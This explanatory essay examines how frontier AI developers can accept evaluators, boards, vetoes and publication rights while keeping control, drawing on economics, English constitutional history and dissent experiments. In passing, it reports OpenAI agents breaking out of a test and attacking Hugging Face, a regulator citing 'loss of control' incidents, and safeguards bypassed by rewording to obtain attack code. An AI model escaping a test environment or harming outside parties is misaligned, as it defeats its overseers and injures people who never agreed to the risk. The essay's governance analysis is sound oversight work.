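# How AI developers can accept internal and external checks while keeping control

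## What does it mean to accept a check and keep control?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Governments, researchers and some of these companies' own employees want them to accept checks. A check is a person, body or rule that can find out about, criticise, delay or stop a decision that someone else has the power to make. The companies' leaders mostly want to stay in control, which here means keeping the final say over decisions and over who sees confidential information. (Keeping an AI system itself under control is a separate, technical problem.)

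The question became pressing in 2026 because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and because Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices. When OpenAI named its first four outside assessors in November, many safety researchers thought the assessors' access fell far short of the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

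A company can give up control of its information while keeping control of its decisions, or the reverse. Decision rights are the powers to propose, approve, carry out and monitor a decision, and different people can hold them. Information rights are the powers to see evidence, question staff and report findings, and they carry no power over the decision itself. A developer that opens all its files to an outsider and then releases whatever it likes has given up its secrets but still makes its own decisions. If it instead lets a committee block any release, it gives up part of the decision, even if it tells the public nothing.

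OpenAI's November agreements grant information rights, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the company may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Some secrecy of this kind is hard to object to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, acknowledges that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets, and adds that doing so makes the models harder for others to study.

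### How a model gets from training to release

Developers start by collecting and cleaning a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general knowledge from that data. In post-training, developers refine it with examples of good answers, or reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. They then add parts such as a chat interface, web access and filters against harmful content. Along the way they run evaluations, using questions or staged situations to test, for example, whether the model can hack or whether it lies. They fix what they find and test again before deciding on release, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes, and often publish some of the results in a report called a system card. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI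 risk* (2026) divides the process into research in sealed-off environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move forward. A check might therefore cover several decisions before the one to release, and a reviewer brought in during the final week would miss them.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, dates from 2023. Its "critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can, almost without human help, find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-defended targets. If OpenAI judges a model's risk unacceptable, it commits to postponing the release or adding safeguards until the risk falls, according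 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Such a framework is a soft check, because the company that must follow the rules also writes, applies and amends them. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, as described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and by August 2026 it was rewriting its rules again, according to the headline of Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also has outside rules to address, and in May 2026 it published a second framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice.

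Checks can come from inside a company. Staff can object to a plan, a risk officer or internal audit unit can test whether safeguards work, and a board can question the chief executive. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move a model forward, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Some companies have also created trusts or separate oversight bodies. Third-party evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are outside organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company for a period, with access meant to be close to an employee's. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test models under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Regulators and courts can also check a company, but they usually act later than the others.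 California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Who proposes, who approves and who knows

Two pieces of economic theory help classify what these checkers can do. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing it), ratification (choosing whether to go ahead), implementation (carrying it out), and monitoring (measuring the results and rewarding or punishing the people responsible). For a new model, a product team proposes a release date, the chief executive or a committee approves it, engineers switch the model on, and someone later reviews the incident reports. Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management" and call ratification and monitoring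 "decision control", which is a narrower use of "control" than the one above.

Fama and Jensen argue that organisations whose managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions survive partly by ensuring that nobody has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. They see this separation in large corporations, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, all of which have some kind of board at the top. A small firm can do without it if the owner knows everything relevant and bears the losses from his own mistakes. Fama and Jensen acknowledge that checks have costs, but think the benefits generally outweigh them when the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people. Knowledge is surely scattered in a company where the engineer who ran a test may be the only one who understands the result.

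In a corporation, Fama and Jensen's checks protect the shareholders, who own whatever is left after the firm has paid everyone else. But a dangerous AI model can hurt people who own no shares, and a board that serves only shareholders will consider that harm only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. So it matters whom a checker answers to, as well as which of the four steps it controls.

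It also matters what the checker knows. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. In their model a superior (a board, for instance) and a subordinate (the management) each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The board succeeds with probability E and the management with probability e. An informed board picks the project it likes best, worth B. An uninformed board accepts what an informed management proposes, because that proposal is worth something to it on average, namely a fraction α of B. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of its own inquiries, the board can expect

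E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

To use invented numbers, if the board has a 20% chance of understanding the matter and management has a 90% chance, management's proposal goes through on trust in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9). The board holds all the formal authority but uses it in 20% of cases.

Time pressure makes this worse. In a version of the model where the board can start its review only after it receives the proposal, having less time makes the review more cursory and a rubber stamp more likely. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then usually have to approve it. The argument fits a release schedule uncomfortably well, though it is theoretical, and Aghion and Tirole admit that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find.

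### Six powers and a Friday release

Suppose a model is due for release on Friday. On Wednesday, a reviewer discovers that anyone can get past its safeguards with a simple rewording and have it write working attack code. What happens next depends on the reviewer's powers. A check can hold six powers, listed here from formally weakest to strongest: to see, to advise, to publish, to delay, to veto and to remove leaders. Assume that a check with one of these powers also has all the powers listed before it.

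A reviewer who has only a right to see can learn about a defect but can do little about it. Leadership still makes the decision, sets the date and controls what the public is told, but it no longer has sole access to the evidence. Companies limit even this right. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, may talk freely only to employees whom the company has approved in advance, Boise State Public Radio reported. The reviewer also needs enough time to find problems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, was promised five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, according to NPR. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

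A right to advise means that leadership has to hear the reviewer out. On Wednesday evening the chief executive receives a memo that recommends a two-week delay and a fix. She can still release on Friday, but she can no longer say that nobody told her. If she cannot judge the defect herself and trusts the reviewer, she may follow the memo, and then the reviewer has real authority without formal authority. The release team is advising her too, though, and Aghion and Tirole's model has only one subordinate, so it doesn't predict which of two contradictory proposals a hurried boss will accept. Advice works best when both sides want the flaw gone. In 2025 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and used them to build an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI counts the work among collaborations that improved its security.

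The third power, to publish, can change the chief executive's decision without taking a decision right away from anyone. She may still ignore the memo and release on Friday, but she knows that the reviewer is then free to tell the public that the company knew about the defect on Wednesday. Suppose releasing on Friday rather than two weeks later is worth $10 million to the company, a scandal over the defect would cost it $40 million, and without the reviewer there is a one-in-five chance of the story getting out. The expected cost of releasing on Friday is then $8 million, less than the gain, so she releases. If the reviewer is certain to publish, the cost is the full $40 million, and the chief executive waits.

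That example assumes that somebody will penalize the company, and there is good evidence from another field that the check depends entirely on this. The American workplace-safety agency, OSHA, issues press releases about violators whose fines exceed a cutoff of 40,000 to 45,000 dollars, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity and estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations afterwards, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), but there was no improvement where unions were weak. Employers seem to have feared what their workers would do with the news. For an AI developer, the people who could act on such news would be customers, regulators, courts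 and its own researchers. If the scandal in the example cost the company only 5 million dollars, the chief executive would go ahead with Friday's release even with the report already online.

A right to publish reduces the company's control over information, though the two sides can negotiate how much. For example, it would be unwise for the reviewer to publish the exact rewording before there is a fix. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. Under them, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also needs a formal company statement, called an attestation, before it can publish what it learned only from talking to employees. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

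With a right to delay, the reviewer can hold the release for, say, ten working days even if the chief executive objects. She still makes the final decision but no longer fully controls the date, which can hurt the company if a rival releases first. The delay gives her time to find out who is right, which may be most of what an urgent decision lacked. It needs a limit, because a reviewer who can renew it indefinitely has a veto. OpenAI says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This may well have been prudent, but a delay that leadership imposes on itself is evidence of a check only if someone else could have insisted on it.

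A veto gives the reviewer at least half of the power to ratify a release, because the model stays unreleased until the reviewer agrees. Leadership still decides what to build and what to propose, and it can propose a repaired model a week after a refusal, but it can no longer approve a release alone. On paper, this gives the reviewer far more power than a right to publish. In practice, a reviewer who learns of a release too late to examine the model will probably approve it, unless he thinks an unexamined release is worse on average than no release. In that case, he should refuse every model he has had no time to examine.

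A veto can also reduce the information available to whoever holds it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's does better by keeping quiet, because a well-informed superior will overrule him. He would have no such reason to keep quiet if nobody could overrule him. If the two sides want much the same thing, a veto can have the opposite effect. A company might therefore be franker with an evaluator who can only inspect and publish than with one who can block its products, if it fears the publicity less than the block.

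The last power, removing leaders, normally belongs to a board. If the board uses it, leaders can lose control of this release and all later ones. It is poorly suited to a defect found on Wednesday, because dismissing the chief executive won't fix the defect by Friday, and a board will hesitate to do so over one bad release. Aghion and Tirole compare powers of this sort to impeachment. When taking back authority causes a loss, the holder does it only to avoid a larger one. The threat of removal can still influence every decision if the board hears about the defect. Because boards need such information, Fama and Jensen expect them to make sure that nobody can fire the top managers who report to them without the board's consent. The reviewer in the example is probably several levels below those managers and so wouldn't have this protection.

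## Why would those in power allow opposition, and when does it become a token?

Some kings and dictators have accepted limits on their power even though they gained nothing obvious by it, much like a chief executive who lets someone else delay a model's release. Historians and political scientists offer three main explanations: the ruler wanted people to believe his promises, he wanted to learn what his own officials were hiding, or he wanted to win over people who might otherwise fight him. The motive affects how strong the check has to be. People have little reason to believe a ruler's promise if he can abolish the check behind it at any time, but he can get information and support from critics who have no power to stop him.

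### Promises that a king could break

In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. He then stopped paying interest too, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) lists four such loans between 1604 and 1625. The Crown broke the terms of every one, and by the 1630s it could not borrow in London or abroad.

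A small game with invented numbers shows the king's problem. A leader's promise is worth 100 to him if others believe it. Once they have acted on it, for example by lending him money, he can gain another 30 by breaking it, for a total of 130, so he breaks it. But the others can work this out in advance, so they don't believe him and he gets 0.

If he now sets up a check that reduces his payoff by 10 and stops him from breaking the promise, the others believe him and he ends up with 90. He is better off because he can no longer break the promise when he would later want to. This is a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because whoever made it will still have reason to keep it when the time comes.

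The check works only if he would lose more by getting rid of it than the 30 he would gain. If he would lose only 20 by dismissing the checker, he would do so and be 10 ahead. The others would foresee this, so he would end up with −10, his loss from setting up a check that convinced nobody.

Concern for his reputation can sometimes keep a ruler from defaulting, even without formal limits. If he expects future loans worth 50 to him, he won't give them up to gain 30 by defaulting. But North and Weingast argue that rulers care less about the future when their survival is at stake, as it often was in wartime. With an enemy approaching, the same future loans might be worth only 20 to the ruler, and he would default. Because reputation fails under this pressure, they see formal limits as a supplement to it. A frontier developer that believes a rival is a month from overtaking it may be under similar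 pressure.

England got such limits after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, Parliament could audit his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast report that government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while interest on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. This suggests that lenders trusted the new arrangement.

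Lenders were slow to lower interest rates, though. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. Britain also paid no less than European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run. If the check reduces the leader's payoff in the game by 10 every year and nobody believes in it for ten years, he has lost 100 before he gains anything. A chief executive who has to raise money this year will probably not wait that long.

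In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) disputes part of this. He points out that lenders have good reason to lend an untrustworthy ruler less rather than charge more, because a higher interest rate makes default more tempting. Before 1693 nobody voluntarily made long-term loans to the English Crown, so there is no earlier long-term rate for comparison. Once such loans existed, their cost fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699. Cox seems right that the amount lent is better evidence than the interest rate. William's war with France explains why he wanted to borrow, but not why anyone lent to him. Still, Cox accepts that Britain needed another generation to borrow as cheaply as its best rivals. A developer that accepts a serious check might likewise find customers and governments becoming willing to deal with it long before they offer it better terms.

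### What made the English limits bite

Cox's account of which reforms mattered is also directly relevant to the powers that a reviewer of AI models might have. With its new audits, Parliament could see how the king had spent his money, but Cox argues that the audits would have been useless if Parliament had been unable to punish what it found. It could punish because it now granted taxes for short periods. After discounting for the wait, Cox values the revenue that Parliament could soon let lapse at about 7% of James II's annual income and about 69% of William and Mary's.

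Even so, cutting off the king's money was a clumsy punishment, since it could lose a war, and removing him was worse. Over time Parliament settled on threatening to withhold funds unless the king dismissed the minister responsible. This threat was easier to believe because carrying it out would do less damage. A board that can punish a chief executive only by dismissal has the problem Parliament had before it found this solution.

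Cox argues that Parliament gained a veto over new borrowing, whereas North and Weingast say it could veto a default. His reason is that nobody can veto a default when the money has run out, because either side can cause one by refusing to pass a new tax. The same limit applies to checks on a company. A committee with a veto can stop a release, but it can't use that veto to make leadership hire safety researchers or repair a model that is already in use.

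Most developers' safety frameworks look weak by this standard. North and Weingast stress that a rule has very different effects when the ruler can easily revise it than when he can't. OpenAI needed no outsider's consent to revise its Preparedness Framework. The revisions may have been improvements, but a framework that a company can revise alone can earn trust only through the company's reputation for keeping to it.

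### Finding out what subordinates hide

Rulers depend on officials they cannot watch. A governor who has stolen the road budget won't report it, and the inspector sent to check on him may take a share. A newspaper can report that the road was never built. In the formal model in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009), free media let a dictator reward and punish officials for what they did, which improves the government. But the public reads the same newspapers and may decide to get rid of him.

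How a dictator weighs these effects depends partly on where his money comes from. If he lives off taxes on a working economy, he needs officials who do their jobs, but if he lives off oil, he can stay rich with incompetent ones and has less reason to take the risk. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin tested this prediction on several years of data from many countries, adjusting for permanent differences between the countries, and found less media freedom where there was more oil wealth, especially in non-democracies. This fits the theory, though oil money also pays for police and censors, which might explain part of the pattern.

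The leaders of an AI company have the same problem with managers, who may play down a bad test result to keep a launch on schedule. Internal critics and outside testers can tell the leaders about that result. On this reasoning, leaders will welcome these critics and testers most when a hidden defect would badly hurt the company, and least when investors will keep funding it regardless of test results.

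*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) responds to the complaint that the American Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. Congress can run what the paper calls police patrols, examining a sample of the agencies' work on its own initiative. Or it can set up fire alarms, which are rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because other people do most of the work and their complaints concern things voters care about. A Congress that rarely patrols may therefore still be supervising, although in practice Congress also does a great deal of routine patrolling.

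In an AI company, a scheduled inspection of safety tests is a patrol, and a hotline for employees is a fire alarm. Alarms work well when the people affected can recognise the problem, as a farmer can when an agency rejects his application. Hardly anyone outside a developer can know that a model's safeguards failed in a test, so the alarm is useful only if the employees who saw the test can use it. Even they may miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, and a patrol by someone with different expertise has a better chance of finding it.

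Who receives complaints is as important as who can make them. If complaints go only to the chief executive, she learns more and gives up nothing, but if they also go to the board or a regulator, she gives up some control over information. A leader who accepts criticism only to learn from it will prefer the first arrangement. It may improve many decisions, but it does nothing about a danger she already knows about and has chosen to accept.

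### Bringing the critics inside

Co-optation means bringing critics or outsiders into an organisation to win support or reduce opposition. The classic study is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) by the sociologist Philip Selznick. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency founded in 1933, built dams, produced electricity and fertiliser, and tried to develop a poor region of the American South. Many locals distrusted a powerful agency run from outside. The TVA announced that it would work through local institutions and gave much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges. These colleges had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organisation dominated by better-off farmers.

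Selznick distinguishes two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation shares the appearance of power, and some of the work, with people whose consent it needs. The TVA's local farmers' associations were mostly of this kind. In informal co-optation, an organisation shares actual power with people strong enough to hurt it, usually without saying so publicly. The TVA did this with the colleges and their allies, who protected it from attack and in return came to shape its policy. The TVA turned against other federal agencies that helped poor tenant farmers and conserved soil, and it gave up its plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

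Co-optation can change the organisation that does it. *New Organizational Leadership* credits Selznick with this insight and applies it to international bodies that recruit private organisations to help them and sometimes lose leadership to them. *Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA's early years, gives more weight to open conflict and ruthless domination, which suggests that Selznick's story of gradual absorption left out some of this. Whether this kind of influence makes an AI company safer depends on who gains it. A safety researcher on an advisory panel might gain some, but so might a big customer that wants faster releases and can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

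Dictators use legislatures to co-opt opponents. In *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, Gandhi and Przeworski (2007) argue that a legislature with several parties gives possible opponents a place to bargain, some influence over policy and a share of the benefits of office, so they have something to lose if the ruler falls. A ruler needs this more when the opposition is strong or when he depends on many people's cooperation. Gandhi and Przeworski found that, among autocrats who held power in the decades after 1946, those who had fewer such institutions than their circumstances called for tended to lose power sooner.

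These legislatures are more than decoration, since their members may get real concessions. But for the ruler, the arrangement succeeds if it keeps him in office. *How Modern Dictators Survive*, a theoretical paper by Guriev and Treisman (2015), helps explain what the public loses. In their model, ordinary citizens can't directly observe whether the ruler is competent, so they rely partly on messages from an informed elite. The ruler can censor those messages or co-opt the people who would have sent them. An AI company that hires its best-informed critics might get better advice, but if it also asks them to keep quiet, everyone else knows less than before.

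### What the critics may say

A ruler who tolerates criticism usually limits it. In constrained opposition, the ruler decides who may criticise and which subjects are forbidden. These limits can be hard to see from outside because much angry criticism may still be legal.

The best-known measurements come from China. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of social media posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services in the first half of 2011. They downloaded posts soon after they appeared, checked later which ones were gone, and found that censors had removed about 13%. They then compared the removed posts with the surviving ones across 85 topics, ranging from politically sensitive to ordinary.

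They found that harsh attacks on the state, its leaders and its policies were no more likely to be deleted than other posts. The censors instead removed posts about events that might bring people together outside the government's control, such as protests, even when the posts supported the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation caused a rush to buy salt, and the censors removed posts about that too, although the rumour had little to do with politics. The main exceptions to the pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which were also removed.

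The method missed posts that software blocked before they appeared and anything people were too frightened to write. The same three researchers addressed part of this problem in a 2014 experiment by submitting their own posts to Chinese sites, and they got similar results. Both studies describe China in the early 2010s, and what the government tolerates may have changed since. Still, the pattern is persuasive evidence that a confident ruler fears coordination more than complaints, since a complaint gives the government information and a thousand people who can coordinate might remove it.

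A company can draw the line in much the same place. Suppose a developer lets any engineer write on an internal forum that the release plan is reckless, but forbids engineers to collect colleagues' signatures, show the test results to the board or call a regulator. The chief executive might learn a lot from the arguments on the forum, and visitors would be impressed by them. But nobody on the forum could make the chief executive change the plan, and the rules would prevent them from going to anyone who could. An outsider judging such a company should pay less attention to how harshly employees may criticize it and more to whether they may act together and whom they may tell.

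Parliamentary democracies have a different institution, the loyal opposition. Its members are loyal to the constitution and openly want to replace the government. In Britain the state has paid the leader of the opposition a salary since 1937, and opposition parties choose the subject of debate on 20 days in each parliamentary session. In March 1979 the House of Commons voted no confidence in James Callaghan's government by 311 to 310. He called an election and lost to the leader of the opposition, Margaret Thatcher, who became prime minister.

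Ordinary criticism carries weight because that vote is possible. A minister has to answer awkward questions from someone who may have his job next year. Few companies have anything like this. The closest equivalent is that shareholders can try to elect new directors, but a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore them. Nor does the firm have a second management team ready to take over, with its own plan and its own access to the facts. A developer that says it welcomes opposition nearly always means the constrained kind.

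### When a check becomes a token

A check can also become a token without anyone forbidding anything. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt formal structures that do little for their daily work because funders, regulators and the public expect a proper organisation to have them, and see it as legitimate when it does. Following the formal rules to the letter could get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

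A check can become a token without anyone lying. For example, a developer's framework might require a safety committee to approve each release. In March the sales team announces a May launch, and the committee meets in April. Its members read the test results and take the job seriously, but a refusal would now embarrass the company in front of its customers, so they ask for small changes and approve the release. After ten releases, the committee has never refused one.

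Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, add a form of decoupling that is harder to notice. In the familiar form, which they call policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule and doesn't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. They think this second form is becoming more common because outsiders now monitor organisations more closely, which makes it harder for them to ignore their own rules. A developer might run every test its framework lists, on time and with complete records, while the tests fail to predict what the model does once millions of people use it.

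More inspection helps against the first form, since an inspector can compare the rule with what people did, but it may make the second worse. If inspectors reward complete files, staff will spend their time completing them, and the inspection will become a ritual. Someone has to ask whether the test measures the danger, and that takes technical knowledge and permission to criticise the rule itself.

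Pepinsky (2014), in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, raises a more general doubt about studies that credit parliaments and parties with keeping dictators in power. Dictators choose these institutions to suit their circumstances. If a ruler with broad support sets up a parliament and then lasts for thirty years, the support may explain both the parliament and the long rule. To show that the institution mattered, a researcher has to show that the ruler would have acted or fared differently without it. Gandhi and Przeworski try to account for the circumstances that lead rulers to create legislatures, but they can adjust only for those they can measure.

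Much the same objection applies to companies. Cautious leaders are more likely to set up a safety committee, but they would also have released models cautiously without one. A good record after the committee's creation is therefore weak evidence that the committee made a difference. Its effect is easier to judge later, if new leaders or a new rival make caution harder to maintain.

England after 1688 partly supports Pepinsky. North and Weingast say that the reforms were forced on the Crown, often violently, and that a king with a standing army might well have won. According to Cox, William conceded Parliament's say over long-term borrowing only in 1693, when he desperately needed money for his war and some of his customs revenue was about to lapse. Parliament had the power before the rule existed, but the rule made that power much easier to use, because members could now refuse a tax instead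 of raising an army. The limits also held when the king strongly opposed them. In 1699, with the war over, Parliament cut his army in England to 7,000 men and made him send home his Dutch guards, even though he personally asked to keep them.

The same kind of evidence in an AI company would be a release that leadership wanted but somebody else blocked, even though blocking it cost the company money. The absence of such a case doesn't prove that the check is a token. A chief executive who expects the committee to refuse a release may never propose it, and then the check has worked without any recorded refusal. To distinguish this from a committee that approves everything, an outsider would need to know which plans leadership dropped or changed before the meeting, and why.

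### How far a company resembles a state

Chief executives resemble rulers in several ways. Both know more than the people who are supposed to check them. Both can often appoint those people and rewrite the rules, and both are tempted to break promises under pressure. Both also depend on outsiders, rulers for loans and taxes, and chief executives for investment, talent and permission to operate.

Unlike most of James I's subjects, an unhappy researcher can leave for a rival company. Her threat to leave can restrain leadership when her skills are scarce, but if she goes, the company loses a critic, and the colleagues who stay may be the ones who mind less. Investors can sell their shares, which puts pressure on leadership if enough buyers share their worries. If the buyers expect a risky release to be profitable, the sale changes who owns the company but puts little pressure on leadership.

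The most important difference is that the law stands above the firm. England had to establish independent judges before lenders could rely on them to hold the Crown to its word, whereas a company can use existing courts to bind itself. In the game above, a contract that makes the leader pay 40 for breaking his promise turns a gain of 30 into a loss of 10, so he keeps it. This makes commitment much easier for a company than it was for a king. But a contract works only if someone has the right to sue and a judge can recognise a breach. A judge could easily tell whether a company had broken a promise to give an evaluator 20 working days with a model. A promise to release only safe models would probably be too hard to judge, because experts would disagree in court about what "safe" meant.

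The law matters most to people outside the company. Someone whose hospital shuts down because of a cyberattack by an AI model may never have worked for the developer, owned its shares or used its products. He can't resign or sell shares, and he has no contract with the developer for a court to enforce. He depends on the duties the law imposes on the developer, whether or not its leaders would have chosen them.

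## Does appointed dissent improve decisions as much as real dissent?

A leader who wants criticism without sharing power can appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against a proposal whatever they believe. Authentic dissent, by contrast, comes from someone who actually disagrees. Appointed dissent appeals to a chief executive because she picks the critic, decides which plans the critic may attack and can end the exercise when she likes. Of the six powers described earlier, a devil's advocate has only the two weakest, to see and to advise.

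### Groupthink and its thin evidence

The usual argument for appointing a critic starts from groupthink, an idea the Yale psychologist Irving Janis made famous in a 1972 book. According to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, the book's main cases were the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Janis hypothesised, in Aldag's summary, that members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically and then decide badly. Among other remedies, he recommended that leaders have someone play devil's advocate.

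Writers have since found groupthink in Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, Ford's decision to sell the Edsel and NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Yet Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of it. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, cites a 1990 review in which most studies only partly supported the groupthink hypotheses.

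Case studies are weak evidence here because they usually start with a fiasco. Suppose a historian studies 20 disastrous decisions and finds that groups eager to agree made 16 of them. If such groups also made 16 of 20 successful decisions, eagerness to agree wouldn't explain the disasters. The historian also knows how each decision turned out, so he may interpret a group member's silence as suppressed doubt when the member may have agreed. Aldag and Fuller's *Beyond Fiasco* compares groupthink to Maslow's hierarchy of needs, another theory that was useful mainly because it prompted research that challenged it. Still, Janis's remedy could work even if his diagnosis is doubtful, and researchers have tested it directly.

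### A critic compared with no critic

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students solve a business strategy problem in one of three ways. In devil's advocacy, half the group wrote a plan and the other half criticised it, then they revised it until both halves could accept it. In dialectical inquiry, the other half also built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debated. In the consensus groups, everyone talked until they agreed.

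Both methods of forced conflict produced better recommendations and underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decision and more eager to keep working together. A chief executive who relies on the same dozen people for years might reasonably care about that.

One explanation, from Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, is that groups that argued made better use of their members' abilities than consensus groups did. The arguing groups' recommendations were significantly better than their average member's. In a meta-analysis of existing experiments, Schwenk (1990) concluded that devil's advocacy worked better than the usual practice of taking an expert's advice without criticism.

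It remains unclear whether a rival plan is worth the extra trouble. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, an experiment with 25 groups, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, though the groups took longer. This was the opposite of the 1986 result. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game, again found dialectical inquiry better, and the players enjoyed that method most.

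All these experiments compare an appointed critic with no critic, or one kind of appointed critic with another. They provide some support for appointing a critic at a company where nobody objects to anything, but little guidance for a company that already has a worried engineer and would rather hear the same worries from someone it has chosen.

### The same words from a different speaker

In 1998 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began to compare appointed and real dissent directly. She describes the work in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Four people sat at a partitioned table and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges that rose in steps of $75,000. The researchers had picked a case in which everyone favoured a low award, and every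 participant started below $150,000.

Each participant saw prewritten messages that appeared to come from the others. In some groups, everyone seemed to agree. In others, one person argued for high compensation, and participants were led to believe either that he meant it or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts. Those who believed the dissenter was sincere had considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had come up with more thoughts in favour of their original position, so hearing a devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves that they were right.

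Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a devil's advocate works better when participants know she believes her arguments. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. Some participants didn't know what the devil's advocate thought, some knew that she disagreed with her arguments, and some knew that she believed them. The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only authentic dissent led them to find more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate who was known to believe her arguments did no better than the other devil's advocates.

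The "authentic" dissenter was also an accomplice reading from a script, so the difference must have come from the participants' belief that she had objected without being asked, rather than from her actual beliefs. A company that hires a sincere critic and gives her the title of critic might therefore make her less influential than she would have been as an ordinary colleague.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which appointed criticism did help. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the discrepancy. The MBA students had to revise their plan until the critics accepted it, whereas Nemeth's participants read some typed objections and then wrote a list alone, without having to satisfy the devil's advocate.

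People who favour an option tend to look for information that supports it. A team that wants to launch a product, for example, might read about similar launches that succeeded. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports another experiment, which studied this tendency in 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had separately preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the one-sided search for information more than the devil's advocate did, and it seems to have done so partly by making the groups less confident. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the experiment had only 67 groups, split across four conditions.

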